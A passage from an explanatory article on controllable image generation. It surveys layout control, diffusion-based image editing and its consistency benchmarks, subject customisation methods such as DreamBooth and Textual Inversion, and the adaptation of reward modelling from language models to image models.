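They also distinguished following the regions from fulfilling the request by swapping the two objects' regions without changing the prompt. The pictures followed the swapped regions closely, with an average IoU of 0.83, so the white car appeared where the yellow one belonged. Against the original layout, the IoU was 0.02. A score that ignored which car was which would have been 0.88, so a benchmark that checks only whether the boxes are full could rate these pictures highly even though nearly all of them fail the request.

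The same pattern appeared in small models that Han and Zhang trained from scratch on simple shapes. The planning models reached an average IoU of 0.722 with predicted positions and sizes, compared with 0.738 for models that drew directly from text after the same amount of training computation. When the positions and sizes were corrected, the planning models reached 0.752. Accurate plans therefore helped, but errors in the predicted plans outweighed the benefit.

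A layout can also make the prompt's wording less effective. In a test with 288 requests, Han and Zhang added a sentence to the prompt asking for the 5 percent gap. Without regions, strict successes rose from 126 to 233. With two regions almost touching, they rose only from 46 to 66, although the gap was the only thing missing in 230 of the original pictures. A user who has drawn two boxes close together and wants more space between the objects will probably do better to move the boxes than to reword the prompt. A language model made most of the measurements in this test, and the experiments with Qwen-Image cover only one adapter and scenes with two objects.

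## What goes wrong when a model edits an existing picture?

An editing model has to make the requested change and leave everything else as it was. Someone who asks for a chair in a photograph to be made red wants the same photograph with only that chair changed. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a program could preserve everything by returning the photograph untouched, or supply a red chair by drawing a new room around it.

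Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, name the two possible errors. An unimplemented change is a requested change that is missing or incomplete in the result. An unintended change is one that goes beyond the request. If the request is "make the chair red", a chair that stays brown is an unimplemented change, and a bookcase that loses a shelf is an unintended one. In one of their examples of unintended changes, an edit meant to add glasses also subtly alters the person's hair and skin.

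Unintended changes are common because diffusion models normally generate the whole edited picture from noise, including the parts that should stay the same. An editing method therefore needs some way to make those parts match the original.

### Tying the new picture to the old one

One way to edit a picture is to start from the picture itself instead of from pure noise. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the input as in training, but only up to an intermediate step, and then denoises it as usual. The inputs were rough coloured strokes or photographs with pasted patches, which the model had to make look real. On a scale where 0 is the untouched input and 1 is pure noise, starting points between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well. More noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the input.

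Other researchers then used the same method with a text prompt that describes the edited picture. Too little noise leaves the chair brown, and too much changes the whole room. There may be no good setting in between, because noise hides fine detail before it hides large areas of colour. Enough noise to hide the brown of a large chair also hides the titles of the books behind it, so the model has to invent new ones.

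A mask avoids this by limiting the edit to an area that the user marks. *Blended Latent Diffusion under Attention Control for Real-World Video Editing* (2024) describes the procedure for models that work on a latent image:

1. The program shrinks the mask to the size of the latent image. The result, $m$, is 1 where the picture may change and 0 elsewhere.
2. At each step, the network denoises the latent image with the new prompt, which gives $z_{\text{fg}}$.
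3. The program takes the latent image of the original photograph with a matching amount of noise, $z_{\text{bg}}$.
4. It combines the two, position by position:

$$z_{t-1} = m \odot z_{\text{fg}} + (1-m)\odot z_{\text{bg}}$$

The two parts may not fit together at first, but the next denoising step can smooth the join.

Very little can go wrong outside the mask, though some detail still changes because compression into the latent image loses information. *High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion* (2022) notes that this makes the edit blend poorly with the original. Inside the mask, the model has no record of the old chair, so it may draw a red chair of a different design. If the new chair is taller, its shadow can't extend past the edge of the mask. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes Differential Diffusion,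 a softer version in which the user sets how strongly each location may change.

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, do without a mask. They start with a picture that the model itself made, and the user edits its prompt. Simply generating again from the same starting noise doesn't work, since changing one word can change the whole composition. But the attention maps largely determine where things go, so the program can reuse them:

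1. It generates the original picture again with the old prompt and records the attention map $M_t$ at each step.
2. Alongside this, it generates a second picture from the same noise with the new prompt, which has its own map $M_t^*$.
3. In the second picture, it replaces the new map with

$$\hat M_t = \begin{cases} M_t & \text{if } t \ge \tau \\ M_t^* & \text{if } t < \tau \end{cases}$$

but keeps the values, the information that each word contributes, from the new prompt.

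The step number $t$ counts down during generation, so the old maps control the early steps, when the composition forms. The user chooses $\tau$, which sets how many steps reuse the maps. Reusing them for too few steps loses the composition, while reusing them for too many can block the edit. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" and reused the maps at every step, the result was still a bicycle. The method also can't move an object, since the old maps hold it in place.

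Photographs are harder to edit because the model didn't make them. The program has to run the denoising process backwards to find noise that would produce the photograph, and the user has to write a prompt describing the photograph. The picture reconstructed from that noise is often inaccurate, so it can differ from the original before anyone edits it. Weaker guidance makes the reconstruction more accurate but limits how much the prompt can change the picture. Hertz and colleagues suggest restoring the unedited areas with a mask that the program derives from the attention maps.

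### Learning from before-and-after pictures

These methods all adapt a model that learned only to generate pictures. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, trained a model to edit. This requires pairs of pictures that differ only in the requested change, which are rare on the web, so they had other models make them:

1. The researchers took 700 real captions and wrote an editing instruction and a new caption for each. For "Yefim Volkov, Misty Morning" they wrote "make it afternoon" and "Yefim Volkov, Misty Afternoon".
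2. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these examples and used it to write 454,445 more.
3. For each pair of captions, Stable Diffusion drew 100 pairs of pictures, using Prompt-to-Prompt to keep the two similar. The share of steps with reused maps varied at random from 10 to 90 percent.
4. A filter based on CLIP selected pairs in which the change between the pictures matched the change between the captions.
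5. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to produce the second picture from the first one and the instruction, with the usual denoising loss.

The finished model needs no mask and no description of the photograph. It has two guidance settings, one for each input:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\big[\epsilon(I,\varnothing)-\epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing)\big] + s_T\big[\epsilon(I,T)-\epsilon(I,\varnothing)\big]$$

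Here $I$ is the photograph, $T$ is the instruction, and $\varnothing$ marks an omitted input. Raising $s_I$ keeps the result closer to the photograph, and raising $s_T$ strengthens the effect of the instruction. Brooks and colleagues found that results closer to the photograph still showed less of the requested edit, although the trade-off was better than with SDEdit.

The training pairs probably encourage unintended changes. Prompt-to-Prompt doesn't keep everything else the same, and the CLIP filter checks for the requested change more directly than it checks that nothing else changed. If the "after" picture of a girl on a dragon also has slightly different hills, the loss rewards the model for changing the hills.

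### Where does an edit end?

Counting unintended changes requires knowing what the instruction covers. "Make the chair red" is fairly clear, although a polished floor should then show a red reflection. "Make it evening" doesn't name any object in the room, yet the window has to darken and the shadows have to change. The lamps should probably come on too. If they stay off, one user will think the edit is incomplete, but another, who wanted a dim room, will see lit lamps as an unrequested change. The instruction alone doesn't settle which result is an error.

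A dataset can determine the answers to such questions without anyone choosing them. The people who wrote "make it afternoon" changed one word in a caption and didn't mention shadows, so Stable Diffusion's output determined what else changed in the image pairs the model learned from.

Small edits raise the same problem. In one example from Hertz and colleagues, changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" also turned the lemons in the background into pumpkins. They present this as a well-preserved background, and the picture is coherent, but a user who only wanted a different cake might have preferred to keep the lemons. A model usually shouldn't change the lighting when it removes an object, but it should if the object is a lamp.

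In *ACEdit*, Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) left global edits, such as a change of art style or time of day, out of their benchmark. They argue that nothing in the picture should stay exactly the same after such an edit, so a comparison with the original can't separate unintended changes from necessary ones. Leaving these edits out makes their measurements clearer, but the results don't cover requests like "make it evening".

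### How well do current models balance the two demands?

Older measures often capture only one of the two errors. Ma, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing*, point out that a pixel-by-pixel comparison is a poor test of object removal, since a correct edit has to change pixels. They instead ask a judge model whether the object is still there. A picture could pass this test even if the editing model had changed the rest of the scene.

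Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GEditBench v2*, therefore rate the two separately. They collected 1,200 editing requests based on what people post online, had 16 models carry them out, and compared the results in pairs. GPT-4o judged which picture followed the instruction better. A judge model that they trained for the purpose decided which one better preserved what the instruction didn't cover. It agreed with human experts on 82 percent of pairs, compared with 77 percent for GPT-5.1. These are some of the resulting Elo ratings from March 2026:

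| Model | Instruction following | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,260 | 846 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,126 | 1,108 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1,111 | 1,030 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 1,095 | 972 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext dev | 849 | 840 |
| GLM-Image | 787 | 1,109 |

GPT Image 1.5 is the best at following instructions and the second worst at consistency, which means preserving the rest of the picture. By the Elo formula given earlier, it should beat Nano Banana Pro about 68 percent of the time on instructions and lose about 82 percent of the time on consistency. GLM-Image has the highest consistency rating of all 16 models, mainly because it often fails to make the edit. Jiang and colleagues call this the "under-editing" trap. Nano Banana Pro does well on both instructions and consistency, so the trade-off isn't strict.

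A public arena for image editing ranked GPT Image 1.5 first at the time. Its voters may care more about the requested change than about the rest of the picture, or they may not compare the rest closely.

In *Rethinking Where to Edit*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give examples of editing models making changes they weren't asked to make. When asked to add something to a picture with a person in it, Qwen-Image-Edit also beautified the person. In another picture, it removed an object as instructed but also moved an elephant. They attribute this to the design of current editors, in which every part of the new picture can attend to the instruction and the original, but nothing marks where the edit should happen. That explains why a face might change, but not why it becomes prettier. A plausible cause, which they didn't test, is training on general human preferences.

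Their remedy brings back the mask, but the program computes it from the model's internal features. For an added object, it uses features from the picture being generated, since the object isn't in the original. For a removed object, it uses features from the original, and for a replacement it combines the two. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 28, it resets everything outside the mask to a suitably noisy version of the original, using essentially the same formula as blended latents.

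On 572 real photographs, this raised Qwen-Image-Edit's consistency score from 90.1 to 94.4 out of 100 and its instruction-following score from 70.8 to 71.2. Step1X-Edit's consistency score, already 94.0, rose by less than a point. The method works less well when the base model shifts the camera angle, because the old background no longer lines up with the new object and the result can look like two pictures stitched together.

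### What happens after several edits?

People often edit a picture several times, using each result as the input to the next edit. Changes too small to notice in one edit can then add up. Dorfman and colleagues showed this with a model from the FLUX.2 family by mixing real edits with the instruction "keep the image as is". The colours shifted and fine detail, such as the texture of fur, disappeared.

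The test for this drift used 252 real photographs, each with a chain of ten local edits. A judge model rated from 1 to 5 how well the final picture preserved everything the instructions hadn't asked to change. The base model, FLUX.2-klein-9B, scored 3.03, and it scored 3.85 after training with the paper's method.

A model trained only on clean photographs hasn't learned to handle its own slightly damaged output, so one study trained a model on chains of its own edits, with a second model, the teacher, providing a correction after each edit. The teacher is given the original photograph and all the instructions so far, combined as one large edit, so the accumulated damage doesn't affect its guidance. When the teacher was also given the previous output, consistency fell to 2.81, lower than with no extra training.

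In one test, showing the editing model the original photograph at every edit raised consistency to 4.08, but the score for following instructions fell from 3.38 to 2.80 because the model started to undo earlier edits. For example, it made a stool yellow in the third edit, but the stool was blue again by the sixth. In a chain of edits, the model has to preserve the user's earlier changes along with the photograph.

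The leading commercial models drift too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MTEdit*, ran 100 chains of eight edits and had a judge model score each step from 0 to 10:

| Model | Instructions, edit 1 | Instructions, edit 8 | Consistency, edit 1 | Consistency, edit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75 | 8.83 | 9.79 | 7.51 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02 | 7.11 | 8.72 | 5.81 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.73 | 6.38 | 9.60 | 4.52 |
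| Qwen-Image-MTEdit | 9.74 | 7.45 | 9.54 | 6.42 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-Causal | 8.89 | 3.17 | 9.21 | 2.41 |

The scoring can make late results look worse than the pictures are. Once a chain scores below 6 on either measure, it gets zero on both for every later edit. Nano Banana Pro's 8.83 for instructions could therefore mean that about a tenth of its chains had failed earlier, while the rest still followed instructions almost perfectly. In that case, the chains that hadn't failed would average about 8.3 for consistency instead of 7.51, which is still a clear drop from 9.79. An automatic rating of the model's picture quality, which this rule doesn't affect, hardly fell, from 4.17 to 4.05 out of 5, so a picture can apparently stay attractive while it moves away from the original.

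Further training the last model in the table on 500,000 editing sequences produced Qwen-Image-MTEdit. A commercial model made each sequence by drawing four successive stages of a picture side by side on one canvas. Because the four stages are generated together, errors are less likely to build up from one to the next.

### Rewarding minimal change

Chains of edits would drift less if each edit changed less. Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that training has never explicitly asked for this, and they add it as a goal through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. They started from FLUX.1 Kontext, an open editing model with 12 billion parameters:

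1. The model makes 16 versions of the same edit.
2. A vision-language model compares each version with the original and lists the unimplemented and unintended changes in words.
3. A language model merges the lists into one checklist for each type of error. It removes duplicates and takes out any "unintended" change that the instruction asked for or directly implied.
4. The vision-language model checks every version against both checklists. Each version gets two rewards, which are the two error counts with a minus sign.
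5. The program standardises each reward within the group, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and then adds the two.

Suppose there are only three versions of the red chair edit, and the two rewards have equal weight:

| Version | Unimplemented | Unintended | Standardised rewards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red chair, but a shelf and a lamp changed | 0 | 2 | 0.71 and −1.41 | −0.71 |
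| Photograph unchanged | 1 | 0 | −1.41 and 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Red chair, all else the same | 0 | 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1.41 |

If the program only added up the errors, the unchanged photograph would score better than the first version, because it has one error and the first version has two. There are many more ways to go wrong outside the instruction than within it, so training on this sum could teach the model to do too little. Standardising before adding rates the two versions as equally bad.

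The training raised the average score on four benchmarks from 5.21 to 5.88 out of 10, according to a judge model that rates edits overall. On 600 examples, the pixels outside the target area changed 8.4 percent less than before. Both rewards were necessary. With only the reward for implementing the instruction, the model changed too much and its score fell to 4.09. With only the reward for avoiding unintended changes, the model ended up producing pure visual noise, in which the judge found almost no unintended changes. Adding the two rewards before standardising them gave a score of 4.35, also worse than no training.

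These gains are modest, and part of the reduction in stray pixel changes may not depend on this particular reward. A model trained with a more conventional pair of scores also reduced them by about 7 percent, though its edits were much worse overall. Human judges preferred the new model to that one, but its poor edits made it easy to beat. A better test compared a different editor, OmniGen2, with and without the new training. People preferred the version with the new training in 54 percent of comparisons and the original in 29 percent, and the rest were ties. Chen, Huang and colleagues didn't repeat the training to see how much the results vary between runs.

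The reward also depends on a language model's reading of what the instruction implies. For "make it evening", step 3 determines whether the lit lamps count as an error. The trained model still has difficulty with some ordinary requests. On one benchmark, the score for removing objects fell slightly, from 5.85 to 5.62. When the instruction was "Include a delicious cake", the model added the cake but removed the dish that was already there.

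## How can a model be shown a particular person, pet or object?

Words alone rarely get a model to draw one particular dog. For *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) showed people four pictures of an object and asked them to describe it well enough for an artist to recreate it, in up to 12 or up to 30 words. Pictures generated from these descriptions had the object's most obvious features but lost finer ones, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. The descriptions also made the model worse at following the rest of the prompt, perhaps because it gave too much weight to the object and too little to the setting.

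A user can give the model a few pictures of the person, pet or object, usually three to five. Early methods stored what the pictures show in a new word or in the model's weights, while most current models take the pictures as input each time.

### Teaching the model a new word

Textual Inversion, the method that Gal and colleagues proposed, leaves the image model as it is and adds one word to its vocabulary, written $S_*$. A text encoder begins by looking up a vector for each token, so the new word needs only a vector of its own:

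1. The program starts from the vector of an ordinary word, such as "dog".
2. It takes one of the snapshots, adds noise, and pairs it with a neutral caption such as "a photo of $S_*$".
3. The model estimates the noise, and the program computes the usual denoising loss.
4. The program adjusts the new vector to lower the loss, changes nothing else, and repeats the process 5,000 times.

The result is the vector

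$$v_* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_v(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $\tau_v(y)$ is the encoded caption with $v$ in the place of the new word. The owner can then type "$S_*$ on a red chair". Learning one word took about two hours, and Gal and colleagues found that it often captured the general idea of an object better than its exact shape.

### Tuning the model itself

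A single vector can only select from what the model can already draw. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore trained the denoising network on the snapshots, each captioned "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own. The word "dog" lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs, such as what they look like from behind. In a test with five subjects, leaving out this noun cut a likeness score from 0.744 to 0.303. When the caption called a backpack a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical.

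Including "dog" in every caption has a drawback, known as language drift. If every picture of a dog in the training set shows the same terrier, the model can lower its loss by making all dogs look like that terrier. DreamBooth counters this with a second term in the loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\lVert \hat x_\theta(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t\epsilon,\, c) - x\rVert^2 + \lambda\, w_{t'}\lVert \hat x_\theta(\alpha_{t'} x_{\text{pr}} + \sigma_{t'}\epsilon',\, c_{\text{pr}}) - x_{\text{pr}}\rVert^2\right]$$

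In this version, the network $\hat x_\theta$ estimates the clean picture instead of the noise. In the first term, $x$ is a snapshot and $c$ is the encoded caption "a [V] dog". In the second, $x_{\text{pr}}$ is a picture the model made before tuning, and $c_{\text{pr}}$ is the plain caption "a dog". The factors $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ set the amounts of picture and noise, $w$ weights the steps, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term.

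Suppose the original model has drawn about 1,000 dogs, including a Labrador. Tuning on the snapshots starts to make the network draw the terrier for "a dog". When it then trains on the Labrador, captioned "a dog", this shift towards the terrier causes a large error, and the update pushes the network back. It can do well on both terms only by drawing the terrier when the caption includes [V] and other dogs when it doesn't.

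Ruiz and colleagues measured the effect of the second term on 15 subjects. Without it, pictures of the subject scored 0.712 for similarity to the real one, and pictures meant to show random members of its class scored almost as high, at 0.664. With it, the subject's score fell slightly, to 0.684, while the score for random members fell to 0.493. The subject's poses also became more varied.

Tuning all of a model's weights produces a separate copy of about 3 gigabytes for each subject. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* that the weights that change most during such tuning are in the cross-attention layers, which hold only 5 percent of the total. Their method, Custom Diffusion, tunes only the weights that turn the encoded text into keys and values, along with the vector of a new word, so each subject takes 75 megabytes.

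Custom Diffusion uses 200 real pictures with similar captions, instead of generated ones, to prevent drift. Without them, a model that had learned "moongate", a circular garden gate, drew something like a moongate when the prompt was "photo of a moon". Generated pictures did no better than none on Kumari and colleagues' measure of drift. But that measure compares the model's output with real photographs, so the result may partly reflect a loss of realism from training on generated pictures.

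### Taking the pictures as input

Even a few minutes of tuning per subject is impractical for a service with millions of users. In *Subject-driven Text-to-Image Generation via Apprenticeship Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) replaced this tuning with a single model, SuTI, that takes a few captioned pictures of the subject along with the prompt. To get training data, they grouped web pictures that probably showed the same subject and tuned a separate "expert" model on each group. Each expert then generated a picture of its subject in a new scene, and SuTI learned to produce that picture from the group's pictures and the new prompt. After filtering, about half a million examples remained.

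SuTI takes about 20 seconds for a new subject, compared with 10 minutes for DreamBooth on the same base model. Human raters judged whether each picture showed the right subject, matched the text and looked real. SuTI's pictures passed all three tests 82 percent of the time, and DreamBooth's 77 percent. SuTI did better mainly because it followed the text more closely, though DreamBooth's pictures looked more realistic.

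SuTI's filter kept an expert's picture only if CLIP rated it a clearly better match for the new prompt than the original pictures were, which removed near-copies. Without the filter, SuTI's score fell to 54 percent. Even with the filter, Chen and colleagues found SuTI less likely than DreamBooth to change a subject's pose or viewpoint. It behaved much like an editing model when given only one example picture, though it could draw new poses when given five.

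### Likeness against the rest of the prompt

The more closely a model reproduces the example pictures, the less it tends to follow the prompt. Gal and colleagues saw this within their own method. Vectors close to those of ordinary words were easy to use in new scenes but lost the subject's details, while vectors far from them kept the details and resisted change. Kumari and colleagues compared three methods on Stable Diffusion, with CLIP similarity for both measures:

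| Method | What it tunes | Match with the prompt | Match with the example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | one word's vector | 0.670 | 0.827 |
| DreamBooth | the denoising network | 0.781 | 0.776 |
| Custom Diffusion | key and value weights, one word's vector | 0.795 | 0.775 |

A model that follows the example pictures too closely copies more than the subject. If the snapshots show the terrier lying on a sofa, the new picture may have the same pose and the same sofa. Ruiz and colleagues found that this happened mainly when the prompt resembled the original setting. The scene can also alter the subject. In one case, a backpack changed colour to match its surroundings. The model also sometimes drew the wrong background when the setting was unusual, such as the International Space Station.

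Showing two particular subjects in one picture is harder still. Textual Inversion failed to place two learned objects side by side, which Gal and colleagues attribute to training on pictures of one object at a time. When asked for a particular cat with a particular wooden pot, DreamBooth left out the cat in three of four sample pictures. Custom Diffusion handled that pair but failed with a pet cat and a pet dog, and with a teddy bear and a toy tortoise. The base model has trouble with these pairs too. The model probably assigns similar subjects to the same parts of the picture, so their features can blend or one can disappear.

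*AlignIT* (Agarwal, Karanam and Srinivasan, 2024) traced much of the trade-off to a custom word's effect on the words around it. In "a [V] playing with a ball in a garden", the text encoder mixes information between words, so the unusual vector for [V] also changes the keys and values for "ball" and "garden". Custom Diffusion changes them more directly by tuning the weights that produce every word's keys and values. In one example, the attention maps for "ball" and "garden" differed greatly from the base model's, and the picture didn't match the prompt.

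AlignIT corrects this during generation, with no further training:

1. The base model receives the prompt with an ordinary noun, "a dog playing with a ball in a garden", and computes keys $K$ and values $V$ for each word.
2. The customised model receives a prompt in which placeholders replace every word except [V], and computes its own keys $K'$ and values $V'$.
3. At each denoising step, the program overwrites the entries for "dog", at position $i$, with those of the custom word, so that $K[i]=K'[i]$ and $V[i]=V'[i]$. The other words keep the base model's keys and values.

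Adding AlignIT to Textual Inversion raised the prompt-match score from 0.67 to 0.78 and the likeness score from 0.83 to 0.84. The gains for Custom Diffusion were smaller, from 0.77 to 0.81 for prompt match and from 0.82 to 0.83 for likeness. The likeness score left out the background, so copied scenery couldn't raise it. Since prompt match improved without reducing likeness, much of the conflict between the two in these methods was avoidable. AlignIT can't simply be added to DreamBooth, because DreamBooth stores the likeness throughout the network and AlignIT draws the picture with the original network. It would also need changes for newer models, where the words' vectors keep changing as the picture forms.

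### Why a pasted copy gets a high score

Most papers on customisation report three similarity scores, each an average of the cosine described earlier for CLIPScore. CLIP-T compares each picture with its prompt. CLIP-I compares generated pictures with real ones of the subject, but CLIP learned from captions, and two different yellow clocks can have the same caption. Ruiz and colleagues therefore preferred the third score, which compares the same pictures using DINO, a network trained without captions or labels and so less likely to ignore differences between two clocks.

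A likeness score of this kind is highest when the new picture is identical to the reference. On DreamBench, the DreamBooth test set of 30 subjects, real photographs of the same subject have an average DINO similarity of 0.774. A program that ignored the prompt and returned one of the reference photos should score at least about 0.774, while DreamBooth scored 0.696 at best. The copied photo would score badly on CLIP-T, which measures how well a picture matches the prompt, but a picture made by cutting out the subject and pasting it into a new scene can score well on both DINO and CLIP-T.

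The scores also rise for reasons unrelated to the subject. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) lists background, colours, lighting, viewpoint and typical poses among them. This may explain why Textual Inversion has the best likeness score in the table above, even though people in DreamBooth's user study chose DreamBooth's picture as the better likeness 68 percent of the time and Textual Inversion's 22 percent. *Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* (2025) shows examples where objects that fit the light of their new scene score lower than less realistic ones.

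Likeness scores from language models that accept images match human ratings somewhat better than scores from DINO or CLIP. For three customisation methods in *DreamBench++* (2024), the correlation with human ratings was 0.47 to 0.55 for DINO, 0.51 to 0.55 for CLIP and 0.58 to 0.64 for GPT-4o. Human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.69.

A better test compares the generated image with a second real picture. For each prompt, *AnyPhoto* (2026) has a photograph of the same people in the scene described, and it compares the generated faces with this target photograph instead of the reference. A face that is closer to the reference than to the target counts as evidence of copying. The test requires such pairs of photographs, so it can't be used for scenes that no one has photographed, such as someone's terrier on the moon.

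### Current methods

Copying remains a problem in newer models that take pictures as input. Zheng, Misraa and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing Capacity from Multimodal Large Language Models for Subject-driven Generation*, attribute this to encoding the text and the reference picture separately. Many of these models receive the reference as a latent image, which preserves fine detail but carries little information about how the subject should fit the prompt.

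Their model, from May 2026, also passes the text and the reference together through a multimodal language model, which handles both words and pictures. In the noisiest steps, when the pose and layout form, the image model gets the reference only from the language model. It then uses both sources for a while, and in the later steps only the latent image, which supplies the details. These are some of the results on DreamBench, along with the average difference in the direction the subject faces:

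| Model | Likeness (DINO) | Text match (CLIP-T) | Turn from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamO | 0.754 | 0.309 | 22.1° |
| USO | 0.748 | 0.321 | 20.8° |
| OmniGen2 | 0.732 | 0.319 | 22.6° |
| Qwen-Image | 0.732 | 0.316 | 17.6° |
| Zheng and colleagues' model | 0.748 | 0.301 | 25.7° |

On the usual scores, the new model has the highest CLIP-I of the five, 0.844, and a DINO score close to the best, but the lowest text match. In a user study of only ten samples, thirty volunteers nevertheless gave its pictures an average of 7.26 out of 10, compared with 6.74 for USO, the best of the four rivals. A larger turn isn't always an improvement, because the angle alone doesn't show whether a pose suits the scene or is arbitrary.

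Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, published in August, train a model to draw on the right part of each reference. Other methods learn from pairs of a reference and a finished picture of the same subject in a new scene, which are expensive to make. CRAFT needs only 10,000 reference pictures with the subject's outline marked. It starts from FLUX.2-klein-9B, which already accepts reference pictures, and trains a small set of added weights to raise several rewards. One of them is the share of attention that falls on the subject:

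$$R = \frac{\sum_r a_r m_r}{\sum_r a_r}$$

Here $a_r$ is the new picture's attention to part $r$ of the reference, and $m_r$ is 1 on the subject and 0 elsewhere. If 60 percent of the attention goes to the terrier and 40 percent to the sofa behind it, the reward is 0.6. Another reward is higher when the same part of the new picture draws on both the snapshot and the words "the dog", which discourages the model from splitting or duplicating a subject. The program then cuts out that part and rewards its similarity to the real subject, as measured by DINOv2.

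XVerseBench, the main test, averages scores for prompt adherence, human faces, objects and animals, and visual appeal:

| Model | Training examples | One subject | Two or three subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | none added | 75.4 | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| XVerse | over 2 million | 76.7 | 70.1 | 73.4 |
| MOSAIC | 1.2 million | 80.1 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| CRAFT | 10,000 | 81.6 | 71.3 | 76.5 |

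The attention rewards alone only raised the overall score to 72.4, and the similarity reward alone to 73.1, so most of the gain came from combining them. Part of that gain may be specific to the test, which also uses DINOv2 to score objects and animals. Face scores are a fairer check, because the test uses a different network for them. With one subject, the face score rose from 66.3 to 84.2.

For images of several people, CRAFT's face score was 61.2, below MOSAIC's 69.9. Park and colleagues suggest that some of MOSAIC's lead comes from reproducing the reference photographs. When prompted for three men chatting, MOSAIC kept the tight cropping of the portraits, which left the faces unnaturally cut off in a full-body scene. This is only one example from a competitor. In a study with 119 participants, however, 55 percent chose CRAFT for keeping the subjects' identity and 15 percent chose MOSAIC.

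### Many references at once

Someone who wants a family portrait with two dogs may need to supply six or more reference pictures. In *MACRO* (2026), the customisation score of Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 fell from 8.27 with up to three references to 4.55 with four or five, and to 0.69 in the group with the most. GPT-Image-1.5's score fell only from 9.67 to 8.23. Some open models may have had too little training on inputs with many references, since *MultiBanana* (2025) notes that an earlier version of the Qwen model may have been trained on three at most.

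A picture can look fine even when the model has used few of its references. In MultiBanana, as the number of references grew, the open model DreamOmni2's scores for following instructions and matching the references fell almost to the minimum, but its scores for realism and visual quality stayed high.

Reference images can also show a style, a background, a pose or the lighting, as in the 395 test cases of *Scaling Multi-Reference Image Generation with Dynamic Reward Optimization* (2026). The model then has to take the pose from one picture, for example, without also taking the person. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), with 2,390 cases, found that models are better at combining several visible things in one scene than at transferring a single fine-grained attribute from one picture to another.

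## Which training methods were taken over from language models?

CRAFT and the editing method that counts unintended changes both train an image model to earn higher rewards. Image researchers took this approach from language models, and Li and colleagues set out the analogy in 2023. A language model first learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, and an image model first learns to remove noise from captioned pictures. Both losses train a model to imitate its training data, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. Language models had needed a second stage of training to become good assistants, so image models would probably need one too.

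Li and colleagues expected this stage to let users mix text and pictures freely in one prompt, and to use new data, losses and rewards to bring the results closer to what people want. One tuned model could then replace the separate tools for layout, editing, prompt adherence and customisation.

### The recipe for language models

The best-known model trained in this way was InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Lamba and colleagues summarise the recipe, which has three steps:

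1. Instruction tuning: the model trains on prompts paired with good responses.
2. Reward modelling: people compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns to give the preferred ones higher scores.
3. Reinforcement learning: the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, usually on the KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ), keeps the model close to the original.

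The first two steps were easy to copy. InstructPix2Pix had already trained an editing model on instructions with the usual denoising loss, and people can compare pictures as well as they can compare texts. The third step was harder because it requires the probability of each response. A language model gives every word a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. A diffusion model provides no such figure for a finished picture, because countless different sequences of noisy versions could have led to it. ImageReward (Xu et al., 2023) concluded that the methods for language models therefore couldn't be used on Stable Diffusion unchanged.

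### Turning comparisons into scores

Reward models for pictures use the same formula as those for text, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each picture a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring picture $w$ to picture $l$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. During training, the loss for each comparison is $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the reward model's score for the picture the annotator preferred and $r_l$ is its score for the other. If the model gives two pictures scores of 1.5 and 0.5, it predicts a 73 percent chance that people will prefer the first. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred the first and 1.31 if the annotator preferred the second. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the prediction nor the loss, because both depend only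 on the difference between the scores.

For ImageReward, annotators ranked between four and nine pictures per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields up to 36 pairs. On 6,399 comparisons kept out of training, the model picked the preferred picture 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for CLIP similarity. Two annotators agreed about as often as the model matched the preferred choice. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 8,000 prompts raised accuracy by only two percentage points, so differences in taste may have limited the model more than a lack of data.

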